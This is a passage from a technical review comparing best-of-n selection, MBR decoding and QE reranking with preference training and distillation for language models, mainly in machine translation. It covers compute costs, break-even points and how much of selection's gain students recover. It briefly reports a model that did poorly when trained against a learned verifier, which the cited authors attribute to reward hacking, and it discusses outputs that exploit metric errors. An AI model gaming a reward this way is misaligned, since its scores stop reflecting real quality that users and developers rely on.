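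Other entries report gains without enough detail to separate the methods' effects. *Laniqo at WMT25 General Translation Task* (Guttmann, Rostek and colleagues, 2025) combines CPO with quality-aware decoding and reports improvements at every stage. In the *M2PO* team's entry, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) followed two rounds of preference training with a form of MBR decoding that also checks how words in the translation align with words in the source, to make the selected translations more faithful. Experienced teams evidently expect selection to help after preference training, but also expect a learned metric alone to miss some errors of meaning.

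### Training a model to be sampled from

Ordinary preference training prepares a model to give one good answer. If a system will draw n answers and keep one, it may do better with a model whose answers vary enough that at least one is likely to be excellent. Inference-aware fine-tuning trains for this by maximizing the reward of the selected output instead of the average reward across outputs.

A problem with right and wrong answers shows what changes. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is correct, and suppose the scorer recognizes a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. Best-of-n then succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. The value of a small increase in $p$ is the derivative:

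$$\frac{d}{dp}\Big[1-(1-p)^n\Big] = n(1-p)^{n-1}$$

For a single sample, this equals 1 for every problem. With $n = 32$, it is about 23 for a problem the model solves once in 100 attempts, 1.2 for one it solves once in ten, and practically zero for one it solves half the time. Best-of-32 already succeeds on problems of that last kind, so further training on them adds practically nothing. Training for best-of-n therefore focuses on hard problems, where ordinary reinforcement learning has few successes to learn from.

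Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, derived training rules of this kind for SFT and reinforcement learning. They tested the rules on mathematics and programming with Gemma models, mainly one with 2 billion parameters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they measured best-of-32 accuracy, using a learned verifier as the scorer, and pass@32, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32.

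Their reinforcement learning method raised best-of-32 accuracy from 26.8 to 30.8 percent and single-sample accuracy from 22 to 26 percent. Selection added nearly 5 points both before and after training, so here the gains from selection and training did add up. The training seems to have made the model better in general rather than specially suited to selection, which differs slightly from the method's aim.

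A single answer from the trained model was also nearly as accurate as the best of 32 from the untrained one. Training had some advantage, though, because it could check answers against the correct solutions to its practice problems, while selection had only the verifier. When Chow and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way with the verifier as the reward, it did poorly, which they attributed to reward hacking.

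Training for pass@n showed the effect on variety more clearly. On MATH, pass@32 rose from 60 to 67 percent. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, pass@16 rose from 61.6 to 67.1 percent with the new method but fell to 59.8 percent with ordinary reinforcement learning. Ordinary training had made the model concentrate on solutions it could already find, so its 16 attempts were less varied. A developer who plans to select among many outputs could therefore get worse results by training for single-answer quality first.

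Verifier errors also greatly reduced accuracy on MATH. Before training, the pool of 32 contained a correct answer for 60 percent of the problems, but the verifier selected one for only 26.8 percent. The method that raised pass@32 to 67 percent gave a much smaller improvement when the verifier selected the answer. The best result with the verifier came from a model trained with that same verifier selecting its outputs, so that it could learn to produce answers the verifier judges correctly. Such a model may need retraining whenever the verifier changes.

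*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) extends the idea to other ways of using several samples and to models that don't produce language. It cites an earlier SFT method for pass@n and a reinforcement learning method for majority voting. All of these methods assume that the developer knows in advance how the model will be sampled. There is still little evidence for this approach in chat and translation, where answers can seldom be checked.

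### Which comparisons are fair

The table shows how far the main experiments meet the three conditions of a fair comparison: the same scorer, starting model and compute.

| Experiment | Same scorer? | Same starting model? | Equal compute? | Who or what judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramos and colleagues, PPO and selection | Yes | Yes | No | Automatic metrics |
| Gao and colleagues, PPO and best-of-n | Yes | Yes | No | A larger reward model |
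| Rafailov and colleagues, DPO and best-of-128 | Same preference data | Yes | No | GPT-4 |
| Chow and colleagues, training and best-of-32 | No, training also used true solutions | Yes | No | True solutions |
| Yin and colleagues, preference training and MBR | Mostly | No | No | Automatic metrics |
| Shiroma, preference training and MBR | No | No | No | Automatic metrics |

The first three come closest to settling the question, but none has the human ratings of both methods needed to do so. When both methods optimize the same learned metric, selection from a large pool has so far scored higher on it than training. This result is fairly secure for translation, but nobody has shown that readers would prefer the selected translations to the trained model's. For chat, the older evidence suggests that the two methods are roughly tied.

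No experiment matched compute between the two methods, and it is not obvious how to do so. In Ramos and colleagues' work, the one-time PPO run for the large English–German set took 288 minutes, while MBR decoding took 212 minutes for a single pass over 2,999 test sentences. Either method can appear to use less compute, depending on how much text the system will translate.

An experiment that uses the same reward model for both methods may favour whichever method that model suits. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can lead to worse results in RLHF than a less accurate one. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but RLHF changes the language model little when the scores are nearly equal, even if their order is perfect. A less accurate reward model with larger differences between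 its scores could train the language model faster. A fairer experiment would give both methods the same preference data and let each use the reward model that works best for it.

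## What does each approach cost in compute?

Whether selection or training is cheaper depends mostly on how many requests the model will answer. Write $g$ for the cost of generating one output, $s$ for the cost of one scorer call, $c(n)$ for the number of scorer calls that a pool of $n$ candidates needs, and $F$ for the one-time cost of training. For $R$ requests, the totals are

$$\text{selection: } R\,\big[n g + c(n)\,s\big] \qquad\qquad \text{training: } F + R\,g$$

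Training becomes cheaper once the number of requests passes the break-even point:

$$R^{*} = \frac{F}{(n-1)\,g + c(n)\,s}$$

Selection methods that choose from the same pool of $n$ outputs need the same $n$ generations but different numbers of scorer calls. Reranking needs $n$ calls, MBR decoding needs $n^2$, and QE filtering to $k$ candidates followed by MBR decoding needs $n + k^2$.

*MBR and QE Finetuning* (Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues, 2023) reports timings for the scoring step on Google's TPU chips. For a sentence with 256 candidates, MBR scoring with BLEURT took 7.65 minutes on a TPUv4, and QE scoring with a version of MetricX took 4.2 seconds on the older TPUv3. Each BLEURT comparison therefore took about 7 milliseconds, and each QE score about 16. The last column of the table applies these rates to a pool of 128 candidates.

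| Method | Scorer calls | Calls with n = 128 | Estimated scoring time |
|---|---|---|---|
| QE reranking | n | 128 | 2 seconds |
| QE filtering to 32, then MBR | n + 32² | 1,152 | 9 seconds |
| MBR decoding | n² | 16,384 | 115 seconds |

### Where the time goes

The compute needed for each call depends on how the metric works. BLEURT processes a candidate and a pseudo-reference together, so every pair needs a full pass through the network. COMET uses a large network to turn each text into a vector separately, then a small network to score combinations of vectors. MBR decoding with COMET can therefore run the large network only $n$ times. This is probably why MBR decoding took Ramos and colleagues only 6 to 16 percent longer than reranking the same 100 candidates, despite needing 100 times as many comparisons.

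Other researchers measured generation and scoring separately. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (Vamvas and Sennrich, 2024) used conventional translation models. *Quit While You're Ahead* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used three language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank Matrix Completion Algorithms* (Trabelsi, Vilar and colleagues, 2024) used a PaLM model with 8 billion parameters and roughly estimated the chip-hours for each language pair. The other rows give seconds per segment. The hardware differed, so the times are comparable only within a study.

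| Study | Candidates | Utility metric | Generation | MBR scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vamvas and Sennrich | 256 | COMET-22 | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Vamvas and Sennrich | 1,024 | COMET-22 | 4.8 s | 23.1 s |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | COMET-22 | 53.5 s | 1.4 s |
| Trabelsi and colleagues | 1,024 | MetricX | 2,500 TPUv5-hours | 48,000 TPUv4-hours |

With large language models and a light metric, generation took 97 percent of the time, so even instant scoring would have saved less than 3 percent. With a heavy metric like MetricX, scoring can take most of the time even when the translation model is large.

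When Vamvas and Sennrich quadrupled the pool, scoring took 14 times as long, close to the factor of 16 expected from $n^2$ scaling. Generation time grew much more slowly than the number of samples, because a chip can process many samples at once. A single sample took 0.2 seconds, and 1,024 samples took only 24 times as long. Measured times are therefore a better basis for a break-even calculation than $n$ times the time for one output.

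### When training pays for itself

Ramos and colleagues timed PPO training and selection on a single GPU, with COMET as the scorer. The table gives their times in minutes. The last column is the PPO training time divided by the extra time MBR decoding took per sentence.

| Dataset | Test sentences | PPO training | Ordinary decoding | Reranking | MBR decoding | Break-even with MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
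| English–German, large | 2,999 | 288 | 5 | 183 | 212 | 4,200 sentences |
| English–French, large | 1,500 | 242 | 3 | 50 | 55 | 7,000 sentences |
| English–German, small | 8,079 | 354 | 13 | 455 | 500 | 5,900 sentences |
| English–French, small | 8,597 | 403 | 16 | 625 | 660 | 5,400 sentences |

Against reranking, the break-even point is slightly later, at 4,900 to 7,700 sentences. Supervised fine-tuning had already taken another 373 to 1,020 minutes, but that time doesn't affect the comparison because both methods started from the fine-tuned model.

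These thresholds are low, about the number of sentences in a novel. But they cover only one successful training run, and reinforcement learning usually takes several attempts to find good settings. Ten runs would raise the threshold to between 42,000 and 70,000 sentences.

Distillation of selected outputs has a different fixed cost, because it pays for selection in advance on a set of training sentences. With $D$ sentences and a fine-tuning cost of $T$, the fixed cost is $F = D\,[n g + c(n)\,s] + T$. If the distilled model replaces the same selection method with the same pool size, most of this cancels:

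$$R^{*} \approx D + \frac{T}{n g + c(n)\,s}$$

Finkelstein and colleagues scored 200,000 sentences for MBR distillation in 5.1 hours on 5,000 TPUv4 chips, or 25,500 chip-hours. Scoring 200,000 live requests of one sentence each would take the same compute, so distillation makes up for the compute used in scoring after about 200,000 requests, and for the compute used in fine-tuning somewhat later. They don't report how long the fine-tuning took, but it was probably a small part of the total, since supervised fine-tuning of a larger model on 500,000 sentence pairs took Ramos and colleagues eight hours on one GPU.

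The threshold falls sharply when the training data come from a method that uses less compute than the one the distilled model replaces. QE scoring of the same 200,000 sentences took 7.3 hours on 32 TPUv3 chips, or 233 chip-hours. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that selecting QE data from 256 candidates per sentence produced no better a model than selecting from 32, so using 32 would cut the scoring compute by another factor of eight.

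| Scoring of 200,000 training sentences | Chip-hours | Requests to repay it, against live MBR | Requests to repay it, against live QE reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBR, 256 candidates | 25,500 | 200,000 | 22 million |
| QE, 256 candidates | 233 | 1,800 | 200,000 |
| QE, 32 candidates | 29 | 230 | 25,000 |

The live methods in the table use 256 candidates. The table counts an hour on either kind of chip equally, which makes QE scoring appear to use somewhat more compute relative to MBR than it does. If a live reranker also needed only 32 candidates, the last threshold would return to 200,000. At 29 chip-hours, the compute used for fine-tuning and generating the candidates also starts to matter.

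A public translation service would very quickly pass all of these thresholds except perhaps the 22 million, while a publisher that translates a few books a year might never reach 200,000 sentences. The calculation also assumes that one output from the distilled model is good enough to replace the selected output.

### Making MBR decoding cheaper

One way to avoid $n^2$ comparisons is to merge the pseudo-references. Vamvas and Sennrich average their COMET vectors and compare each candidate with that average:

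$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f\big(e(h), e(y_j), e(x)\big) \;\approx\; f\Big(e(h),\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} e(y_j),\; e(x)\Big)$$

Here $e$ turns a text into a vector and $f$ is the small scoring network. Because $f$ isn't linear in the pseudo-reference's vector, the two sides are not exactly equal, and the method loses some accuracy. A more careful version uses the average only to find the best 20 candidates, then compares those with all the pseudo-references.

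The table gives the total time per segment and the BLEURT score, averaged over four translation directions.

| Method | 256 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MBR | 2.9 s, 74.76 | 27.9 s, 74.93 |
| Averaged pseudo-references | 1.6 s, 74.56 | 5.9 s, 74.67 |
| Averaging, then standard MBR on the best 20 | 1.7 s, 74.70 | 6.3 s, 74.87 |

Beam search took 0.2 seconds and scored 73.17. With 1,024 candidates, averaging kept 85 percent of MBR decoding's gain over beam search, and the two-step version kept 97 percent. But standard MBR with 256 candidates was faster than averaging with 1,024 and scored slightly higher, so a developer may be able to use a smaller pool instead of an approximation.

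Averaging also works with chrF, using the counts of character sequences. It does not work directly with BLEURT, because BLEURT has no separate vector for each pseudo-reference.

Pruning works with any metric. In a method that Cheng and Vlachos published in 2023, the decoder first compares all candidates with a few pseudo-references. It then uses resampling to estimate which candidates could still score highest, drops the others, and compares the rest with more pseudo-references. When Chen and colleagues applied this method to pools of 512 candidates, scoring time fell from 1.40 to 0.33 seconds per segment with almost no change in any quality metric.

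Low-rank completion, the method of Trabelsi and colleagues, computes a random fraction of the comparisons and estimates the rest. It resembles the way a recommendation system predicts ratings for films that a user hasn't seen. The table of utilities is approximated by the product of two thin matrices, with a column $a_i$ for each candidate and $b_j$ for each pseudo-reference:

$$\min_{a,b}\; \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{computed}} \big(M_{ij} - a_i^{\top} b_j\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\sum_i \|a_i\|^2 + \sum_j \|b_j\|^2\Big)$$

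The algorithm alternates between solving for the candidates' columns and the pseudo-references' columns. It then fills in the missing utilities and, as usual, picks the candidate with the highest average.

This works only if a few patterns explain most of the table. As evidence, Trabelsi and colleagues report that in MetricX tables with 128 candidates, the largest singular value averaged 93.4 and the second 3.8. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because if every utility were 0.73, the largest singular value would also be about 93 and the others zero, but the table would give no basis for choosing a candidate.

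The next table compares full MBR decoding for English–German with three methods that make one-sixteenth as many comparisons. All four used MetricX as the utility metric. The COMET-22 scores are for pools of 128 candidates, and the MQM scores (lower is better) are for pools of 256.

| Method | COMET-22 | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Full MBR | 83.52 | 1.17 |
| Low-rank completion | 83.63 | 1.37 |
| A quarter of the candidates | 83.52 | 1.57 |
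| All candidates, fewer pseudo-references | 82.90 | 1.75 |

Neither completion nor a smaller pool lowered COMET-22 scores. Professional translators preferred the full method and ranked completion second. However, they rated only 65 examples, chosen because all four methods produced different translations, so the loss on ordinary text is uncertain and probably smaller. Unlike completion, the smaller pool also cuts generation compute by three-quarters.

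That difference matters more as translation models grow. In tests by Chen and colleagues, pruning and completion sped up the whole process by at most 5 percent, because both still generate every candidate.

### Giving each input the candidates it needs

To generate fewer samples without losing quality, a system has to draw fewer for the inputs that need them least, which a fixed pool size doesn't allow. In the experiment by Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, about 60 percent of sentences had nearly all their gain by 128 candidates. For those sentences, most of a pool of 1,024 was wasted, but a pool of 128 would have been too small for the rest.

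*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2026) gives an example of best-of-n with two prompts, one that gets a good answer in 95 percent of samples and one that does in 5 percent. With 25 samples each, the expected number of prompts with a good answer is 1.72. If each prompt first gets 10 samples and the remaining 30 go to whichever has no good answer yet, the expected number rises to 1.87.

Their method, AdaBoN, applies this idea to a batch of prompts with continuous rewards. It draws $d$ samples for each prompt and fits a smooth curve to their rewards. From that curve it estimates the best reward that $j$ further samples would give:

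$$V(j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{r_1,\dots,r_d,\; z_1,\dots,z_j\}\big]$$

The $r$'s are the rewards already seen, and the $z$'s are draws from the curve. AdaBoN then assigns the remaining samples one at a time, always to the prompt where one more would raise $V$ most. Because each sample adds less than the one before, this gives the best allocation if the curves are accurate.

AdaBoN was tested on batches of five prompts with an average of 120 samples per prompt, 90 of which went to the first stage. In the median batch, it beat an equal split in 54 to 62 percent of comparisons, depending on the language and reward models. It was competitive with equal splits that used 20 percent more samples, and its advantage grew with larger batches. Since Raman and colleagues judged success by the same reward that selected the outputs, we don't know whether people would see a benefit. AdaBoN might give extra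 samples to prompts where the reward model is easiest to exploit.

QUIT, Chen and colleagues' method, handles one sentence at a time. In each round, it generates eight candidates, scores the pool and records the best score. After eight rounds, it checks how much the best score has varied. It stops if the variation is at most 0.001. Otherwise, it continues for another eight rounds, up to a limit of 512 candidates.

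Across three models and 19 language pairs, QUIT made MBR decoding 1.5 to 2.7 times faster and QE reranking 3.4 to 4.1 times faster. Most quality metrics stayed within 5 percent of a standard deviation of their original values. These speedups are relative to a fixed pool of 512 candidates, so a smaller fixed pool would also save part of that time. For MBR decoding, QUIT's average generation time was about the same as a fixed pool of 240 candidates would need.

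Stopping early sometimes improved the translations. With QE reranking of output from the translation model Hy-MT2 on the 2024 test data, QUIT lowered the QE score from 0.837 to 0.832. But chrF++, a variant of chrF, rose from 47.7 to 48.5, and the average penalty from a language-model judge fell from 2.37 to 2.06. Scoring the last few hundred candidates may mostly have added chances for QE errors. With Qwen3 on the 2025 data, however, QUIT's translations scored slightly worse on all three learned or model-based metrics, so early stopping doesn't reliably correct metric bias.

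A stable score is also an imperfect sign that more search won't help. Chen and colleagues measured how well stability ranks cases by how much quality stopping would lose or gain, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The average was about 0.36 for MBR decoding and 0.16 for reranking.

For MBR decoding, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found a better signal than QUIT's in how much the current candidates differ in meaning, measured as one minus their average COMET similarity. MBR decoding already computes these similarities, so the signal requires no extra compute. They gave every sentence 8 candidates and expanded the pool to 256 for only some sentences. Choosing those sentences by diversity of meaning came closest to a perfect choice. For reranking, future gains were harder to predict with any signal. The experiment wasn't designed to show that selective expansion beats splitting the same compute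 equally across sentences, and Garcia Gilabert and colleagues leave that test to future work.

### Latency, memory and retraining

A method that uses less compute can still make the user wait longer. With enough chips, a provider can generate all 512 candidates at once, in about the time the longest one takes. QUIT needs at least eight rounds in sequence, so its speedups on two GPUs may not hold with that many chips. Raman and colleagues limited AdaBoN to two rounds for this reason, but it needs several prompts at once and doesn't suit requests that arrive one at a time. Any selection method must also finish its candidates before showing the first word, while a fine-tuned model can show its answer as it writes.

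Selecting outputs at inference time also requires memory for the scorer whenever the system is running. A metric with 12 billion parameters, such as MetricX-25, takes about 24 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, not counting working memory. That would fill the graphics card Vamvas and Sennrich used. Chen and colleagues left recent MetricX models out of their reranking experiments because running them at that scale would have taken too much compute. Preference fine-tuning requires the scorer only during training or while the developer prepares the data.

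Training has to be repeated, using the fixed compute $F$ again, whenever preferences or the base model change, so it saves compute only if more than $R^{*}$ requests arrive between changes. The times from Ramos and colleagues imply thresholds low enough that a busy service could retrain every week and still save compute. With MBR distillation on 200,000 sentences, each change adds another 200,000 requests to the break-even point. A company whose customers have different preferences has to train once per customer, unless it keeps one model and gives each customer a different scorer.

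Selection can use a new scorer or base model immediately, although the best pool size may change. Adding learned components to selection reduces this flexibility. Raman and colleagues point out that an earlier adaptive method, which trains a separate model to predict the value of drawing more samples, needs retraining whenever the language model, prompt type, decoding strategy or total budget changes.

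## Does training on selected translations reproduce the gain of selecting them?

Distillation saves compute only if one output from the trained model is about as good as the selected output it replaces. Finkelstein and colleagues tested this for translation in 2023 and found that the result depended heavily on the metric. A model trained on its own selected translations scored better than selection itself on COMET-20, an older version of COMET, but kept only about a quarter of the gain on BLEURT, the metric used to make the selections.

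### How MBR and QE fine-tuning work

A teacher model samples 256 candidate translations for each source sentence, and a metric selects one. MBR fine-tuning selects it using MBR decoding with BLEURT, while QE fine-tuning uses reranking with an early version of MetricX-QE. The student model then learns from the selected translations by ordinary SFT. It translates new text with beam search, so each request needs only one output. The method itself needs no human translations, and source sentences are plentiful.

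In self-training, the teacher and the student are the same model. A stronger teacher can help the student more, but only self-training shows how well training reproduces selection.

The student was a conventional translation model with 375 million parameters. It learned from either about 30,000 source sentences from old WMT test sets, which also have human translations, or 200,000 from the web. The stronger teacher was Google's large language model PaLM-2 Bison, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on the same human translations. The table gives English–German scores on WMT's 2022 test data. Higher is better in every column, including the one for this version of MetricX.

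| Model | COMET-20 | BLEURT | MetricX-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, beam search | 57.79 | 76.78 | 80.52 |
| Base model, QE reranking | 59.21 | 78.01 | 82.92 |
| Base model, MBR decoding | 59.35 | 81.09 | 82.29 |
| Tuned on its own beam search output, 30,000 sentences | 57.08 | 76.14 | 79.99 |
| Tuned on its own MBR output, 30,000 | 58.02 | 77.34 | 80.36 |
| Tuned on its own QE-reranked output, 30,000 | 59.63 | 77.24 | 81.25 |
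| Tuned on human translations, 30,000 | 60.95 | 77.49 | 81.53 |
| Tuned on its own MBR output, 200,000 | 59.94 | 77.79 | 81.42 |
| Tuned on its own QE-reranked output, 200,000 | 60.49 | 77.57 | 81.43 |
| Tuned on human translations, then PaLM-2's MBR output, 200,000 | 63.62 | 79.39 | 82.85 |

Training on the model's own beam search output lowered every score, so the gains came from the selection and not from extra training on its own text. Human translations still helped more per sentence. Training on 30,000 QE-selected translations did about as well on COMET-20 as training on 5,000 human ones.

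Results in other translation directions were similar or better. For German–English, MBR fine-tuning raised COMET-20 from 51.8 to 53.3, and QE fine-tuning raised it to 55.1, slightly more than fine-tuning on human translations did. For English–Japanese, only 1,000 human translations were available, and fine-tuning on them raised the score from 47.0 to 51.0. Fine-tuning on 200,000 of the model's own QE selections raised it to 53.7.

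The best English–German result came from combining selection with a better teacher. The student had already been tuned on human translations. Further training on PaLM-2's greedy output added 0.7 points, and training on the student's own MBR output added 0.5. Training on PaLM-2's MBR output added 2.7, more than twice the sum of those gains, and the student then outscored the top system at WMT 2022 (63.26). Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that the small model's samples make poor pseudo-references while PaLM-2's are good enough. This would also explain why QE fine-tuning mostly did better than MBR fine-tuning in self-training and worse with PaLM-2 as the teacher.

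### How much of the gain the student recovers

The published scores allow a simple calculation. For any metric $m$, the share of the gain that a student recovers is

$$\text{share} = \frac{m(\text{student}) - m(\text{base})}{m(\text{selection}) - m(\text{base})}$$

where the student and the base model both use beam search, and "selection" is the base model with MBR decoding or QE reranking. A share of 100 percent means that one output from the student scores as well as the selected output it would replace.

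| Metric | MBR, 30,000 sentences | MBR, 200,000 | QE, 30,000 | QE, 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEURT | 13% | 23% | 37% | 64% |
| MetricX-XXL | −9% | 51% | 30% | 38% |
| COMET-22 | −2% | 76% | 69% | 36% |
| COMET-20 | 15% | 138% | 130% | 190% |

COMET-20 is the only metric on which any of these students scores higher than selection. On its successor, COMET-22, all four score lower, and the effect of using more sentences for QE fine-tuning reverses. The claim that a student can outperform its own selected outputs therefore depends on one metric and on small differences, since selection itself gained only about 1.5 points on COMET-20.

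COMET-20 may also underrate selected translations. When PaLM-2 was the teacher, QE reranking lowered its COMET-20 score from 63.2 to 60.9 but raised its MetricX-XXL score from 83.6 to 84.3. Either COMET-20 underrated the reranked translations, in which case the shares in the last row are too high, or reranking made a strong model's translations worse, as human raters found with Gemini in 2024.

### Partial learning or less metric bias?

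A student that reproduces a low share of selection's gain on the selecting metric could have learned different mixes of quality and errors. Suppose selection raises a metric's score by 4 points, of which 2 are real quality and 2 are metric errors in the translation's favour. A student that learns half of the quality and none of the errors gains 1 point, and so does a student that learns a quarter of both. On the selecting metric, both students reproduce 25 percent of the gain. On a metric with unrelated errors, the first would reproduce 50 percent and the second still 25 percent.

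MBR fine-tuning on 200,000 sentences looks like the better case, in which the student learns quality better than it learns the selecting metric's errors. The student's share of the gain from selecting is 23 percent on BLEURT, 51 percent on MetricX-XXL and 76 percent on COMET-22. With QE fine-tuning on the same sentences, it looks as if the student learned quality and errors about equally well. Its share is 38 percent on MetricX-XXL, a close relative of the selecting metric, and 36 percent on COMET-22.

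The evidence is clearer that the students learned the selection only in part. A student that copied QE reranking perfectly would produce each translation as often as reranking selects it, so its random samples would score 59.21 on COMET-20, the same as reranked translations. Samples from the student trained on 30,000 QE selections scored 55.91. Samples from the corresponding MBR student scored 57.69, closer to MBR decoding's 59.35. The two students' translations also overlapped more with each other than with those of their own teachers.

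With beam search, however, the QE student scored 59.63. If its advantage over reranking on COMET-20 reflects better translations, it probably comes from combining a partly learned preference with a search for high-probability outputs, which reranking random samples does not include.

There is some reason to expect a student model to inherit fewer of the metric's erratic errors than its systematic ones. The chance quirks of wording that the metric overrates differ from sentence to sentence, so the student has no pattern to learn from them. But if the metric regularly scores smooth phrasing above exact meaning, thousands of training examples will reflect that bias, and the student can learn it like any other feature of style.

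The results of one ablation do look like learned bias. The researchers took the model tuned on human translations and trained it on its own MBR selections for 30,000 web sentences. BLEURT rose from 77.5 to 78.3, but COMET-20 fell from 60.95 to 60.06. With 200,000 sentences, both scores rose.

Pombal and colleagues found milder interference with data filtering than with MBR decoding, but data filtering is only a rough parallel to training on selected translations. The filtered data were existing translations, not ones chosen with the metric from hundreds of a model's outputs for the same sentence.

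Professional translators rated five of the English–German systems with MQM, where lower is better. Beam search with the base model scored 1.422 and QE reranking 1.289. The model tuned on human translations scored 1.183. Further training on its own QE selections lowered this to 1.099, and on PaLM-2's to 1.085.

These ratings support QE fine-tuning, but they can't be used to calculate how much of the gain from QE reranking it recovers. Both QE-tuned students started from the model that had already learned from human translations, so most of their lead over QE reranking comes from those translations. A fair comparison would need ratings for QE reranking of that same model, and there are none. The QE step itself added only 0.084 points, and the scores were published without a significance test. Nobody rated the output of an MBR-tuned student, which is where the automatic metrics disagree most.

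### Selecting or training a second time

A student model trained on selected outputs can still generate several candidates, and a metric can select among them again. The table shows how this second selection affected COMET-20 scores for English–German.

| Student's training data | Beam search | MBR decoding | QE reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own MBR output, 30,000 sentences | 58.02 | 55.21 | 60.03 |
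| Own QE output, 30,000 | 59.63 | 60.32 | 60.13 |
| Human translations, then own MBR output, 200,000 | 61.49 | 59.35 | 61.62 |
| Human translations, then own QE output, 200,000 | 61.11 | 61.15 | 60.92 |
| Human translations, then PaLM-2's MBR output, 200,000 | 63.62 | 62.30 | 63.05 |
| Human translations, then PaLM-2's QE output, 200,000 | 62.35 | 61.76 | 60.56 |

Every MBR-tuned student did worse with MBR decoding than with beam search. When both used MBR decoding, the student trained on 30,000 sentences scored four points below the untrained model. Selecting with the other metric worked better in all six cases. It clearly helped the students trained on 30,000 sentences, barely helped those trained on their own 200,000, and hurt those taught by PaLM-2.

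Finkelstein and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the selecting metric, which could be severe when selection is repeated. If a student model perfectly copied best-of-256 selection, choosing the best of 256 of its outputs would be like choosing from about 65,000 original samples. Real students copy far less exactly, so the effective pool is smaller, but selecting again with the same metric still further favors translations that the metric overrates. The scores are all COMET-20, so people might judge the second selection less harshly.

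A second round of training also hurt. The researchers used the QE-tuned student to generate and select new translations of the same 30,000 sentences, then trained it on them. COMET-20 fell from 59.63 to 58.06, and MetricX-XXL fell from 81.25 to 80.48, the latter slightly below the untrained model's score. The MetricX-XXL drop would be surprising if the student was simply learning to score well on the MetricX family of metrics. Reusing the same small set of sentences may have contributed to the decline.

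Guttmann, Pokrywka and colleagues (2024), in *Chasing COMET*, had more success with repeated rounds. They used COMET-22 as the utility metric and took 50 candidates per sentence from beam search, a small pool of fairly good translations. For Czech–Ukrainian, the model translated the source side of its own training data, about 8 million sentences, and continued training on the selected translations. The table gives scores on WMT's 2022 test data.

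| Training | COMET-22 | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 87.21 | 74.98 | 58.4 |
| First round | 88.52 | 76.39 | 60.0 |
| Second round | 88.85 | 76.41 | 60.3 |
| Third round | 88.96 | 75.78 | 60.1 |

The first round improved all three metrics. By the third, only COMET-22 was still rising, and BLEURT had fallen below its level after the first round. For English–German medical texts, the second round brought no improvement. These results suggest stopping after one or two rounds, and deciding when to stop with a different metric from the one used to select the translations.

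Guttmann and colleagues also trained an English–Hausa model on translations selected with one of two metrics. Training on COMET-22 selections raised the score on AfriCOMET, a metric built for African languages, by 2.2 points, compared with 2.6 for training on AfriCOMET selections. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on which metric was used for selection, although the two are closely related. The study had no control trained on ordinary beam search output and no human ratings.

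### Training on ranked pairs

SFT trains only on the winning translation. *Direct Preference Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the whole ranking. The model samples 8 to 32 translations of each source sentence, and MBR decoding with BLEURT ranks them. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-ranked translation in pairs drawn from that ranking.

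They compared four ways of making pairs. With 32 candidates, pairing the best with the worst gave a BLEURT score of 63.9 for Chinese–English. Adding the middle candidate, to make the pairs best–middle and middle–worst, gave 63.6. Pairing every candidate with the next one in the ranking gave 60.4, and skipping candidates so that the members of a pair lie further apart gave 62.9. Pairing neighbours did worst, although it produced 31 pairs per sentence instead of one or two. Neighbours differ little in quality, so their order is probably often wrong. Most candidates also appear once as the chosen translation and once as the rejected one, which gives the model little to learn from.

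The main tests used versions of BLOOMZ, a multilingual language model with 7.1 billion parameters. The table shows results for the version that its developers had tuned for translation. Each cell gives the BLEURT score, then the COMET-22 score.

| Test set | Beam search | MBR, 8 candidates | MBR, 32 candidates | After DPO, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, 2021 | 60.3 / 77.0 | 61.6 / 77.6 | 63.4 / 78.3 | 63.9 / 78.7 |
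| English–Chinese, 2021 | 59.2 / 80.9 | 62.6 / 82.3 | 64.9 / 82.9 | 64.0 / 83.6 |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 60.9 / 75.5 | 63.0 / 76.5 | 64.8 / 77.2 | 65.1 / 77.9 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 59.0 / 79.1 | 64.7 / 81.4 | 66.8 / 82.1 | 67.6 / 83.7 |
| French–English | 74.8 / 85.4 | 75.4 / 85.5 | 76.3 / 86.0 | 76.5 / 86.8 |
| English–French | 70.3 / 83.5 | 71.0 / 83.3 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 71.9 / 84.6 |

A single output from the trained model scored higher than MBR decoding with 32 candidates on COMET-22 in all six tests and on BLEURT in four. The trained model recovered 55 to 116 percent of the BLEURT gain from MBR decoding, compared with 23 percent for MBR fine-tuning with SFT.

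Several differences could explain that gap. DPO also makes poor translations less likely, and BLOOMZ was a fairly weak translator that produced many of them. The best of 32 candidates is also easier to match than the best of 256. None of these experiments trained the same model on the same selections with both SFT and DPO, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the rejected translations.

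The method also depends on selection improving the translations. Another version of BLOOMZ had gone through supervised fine-tuning on French–English. MBR decoding with 32 candidates raised its COMET-22 score only from 86.6 to 86.9, and DPO on the rankings lowered it to 83.4.

The results depended heavily on $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This test used Chinese–English data from 2021 and eight candidate translations per sentence.

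| β | BLEU | BLEURT | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.4 | 60.3 | 77.0 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 64.5 | 71.3 |
| 0.3 | 11.8 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3 | 64.0 | 76.1 |
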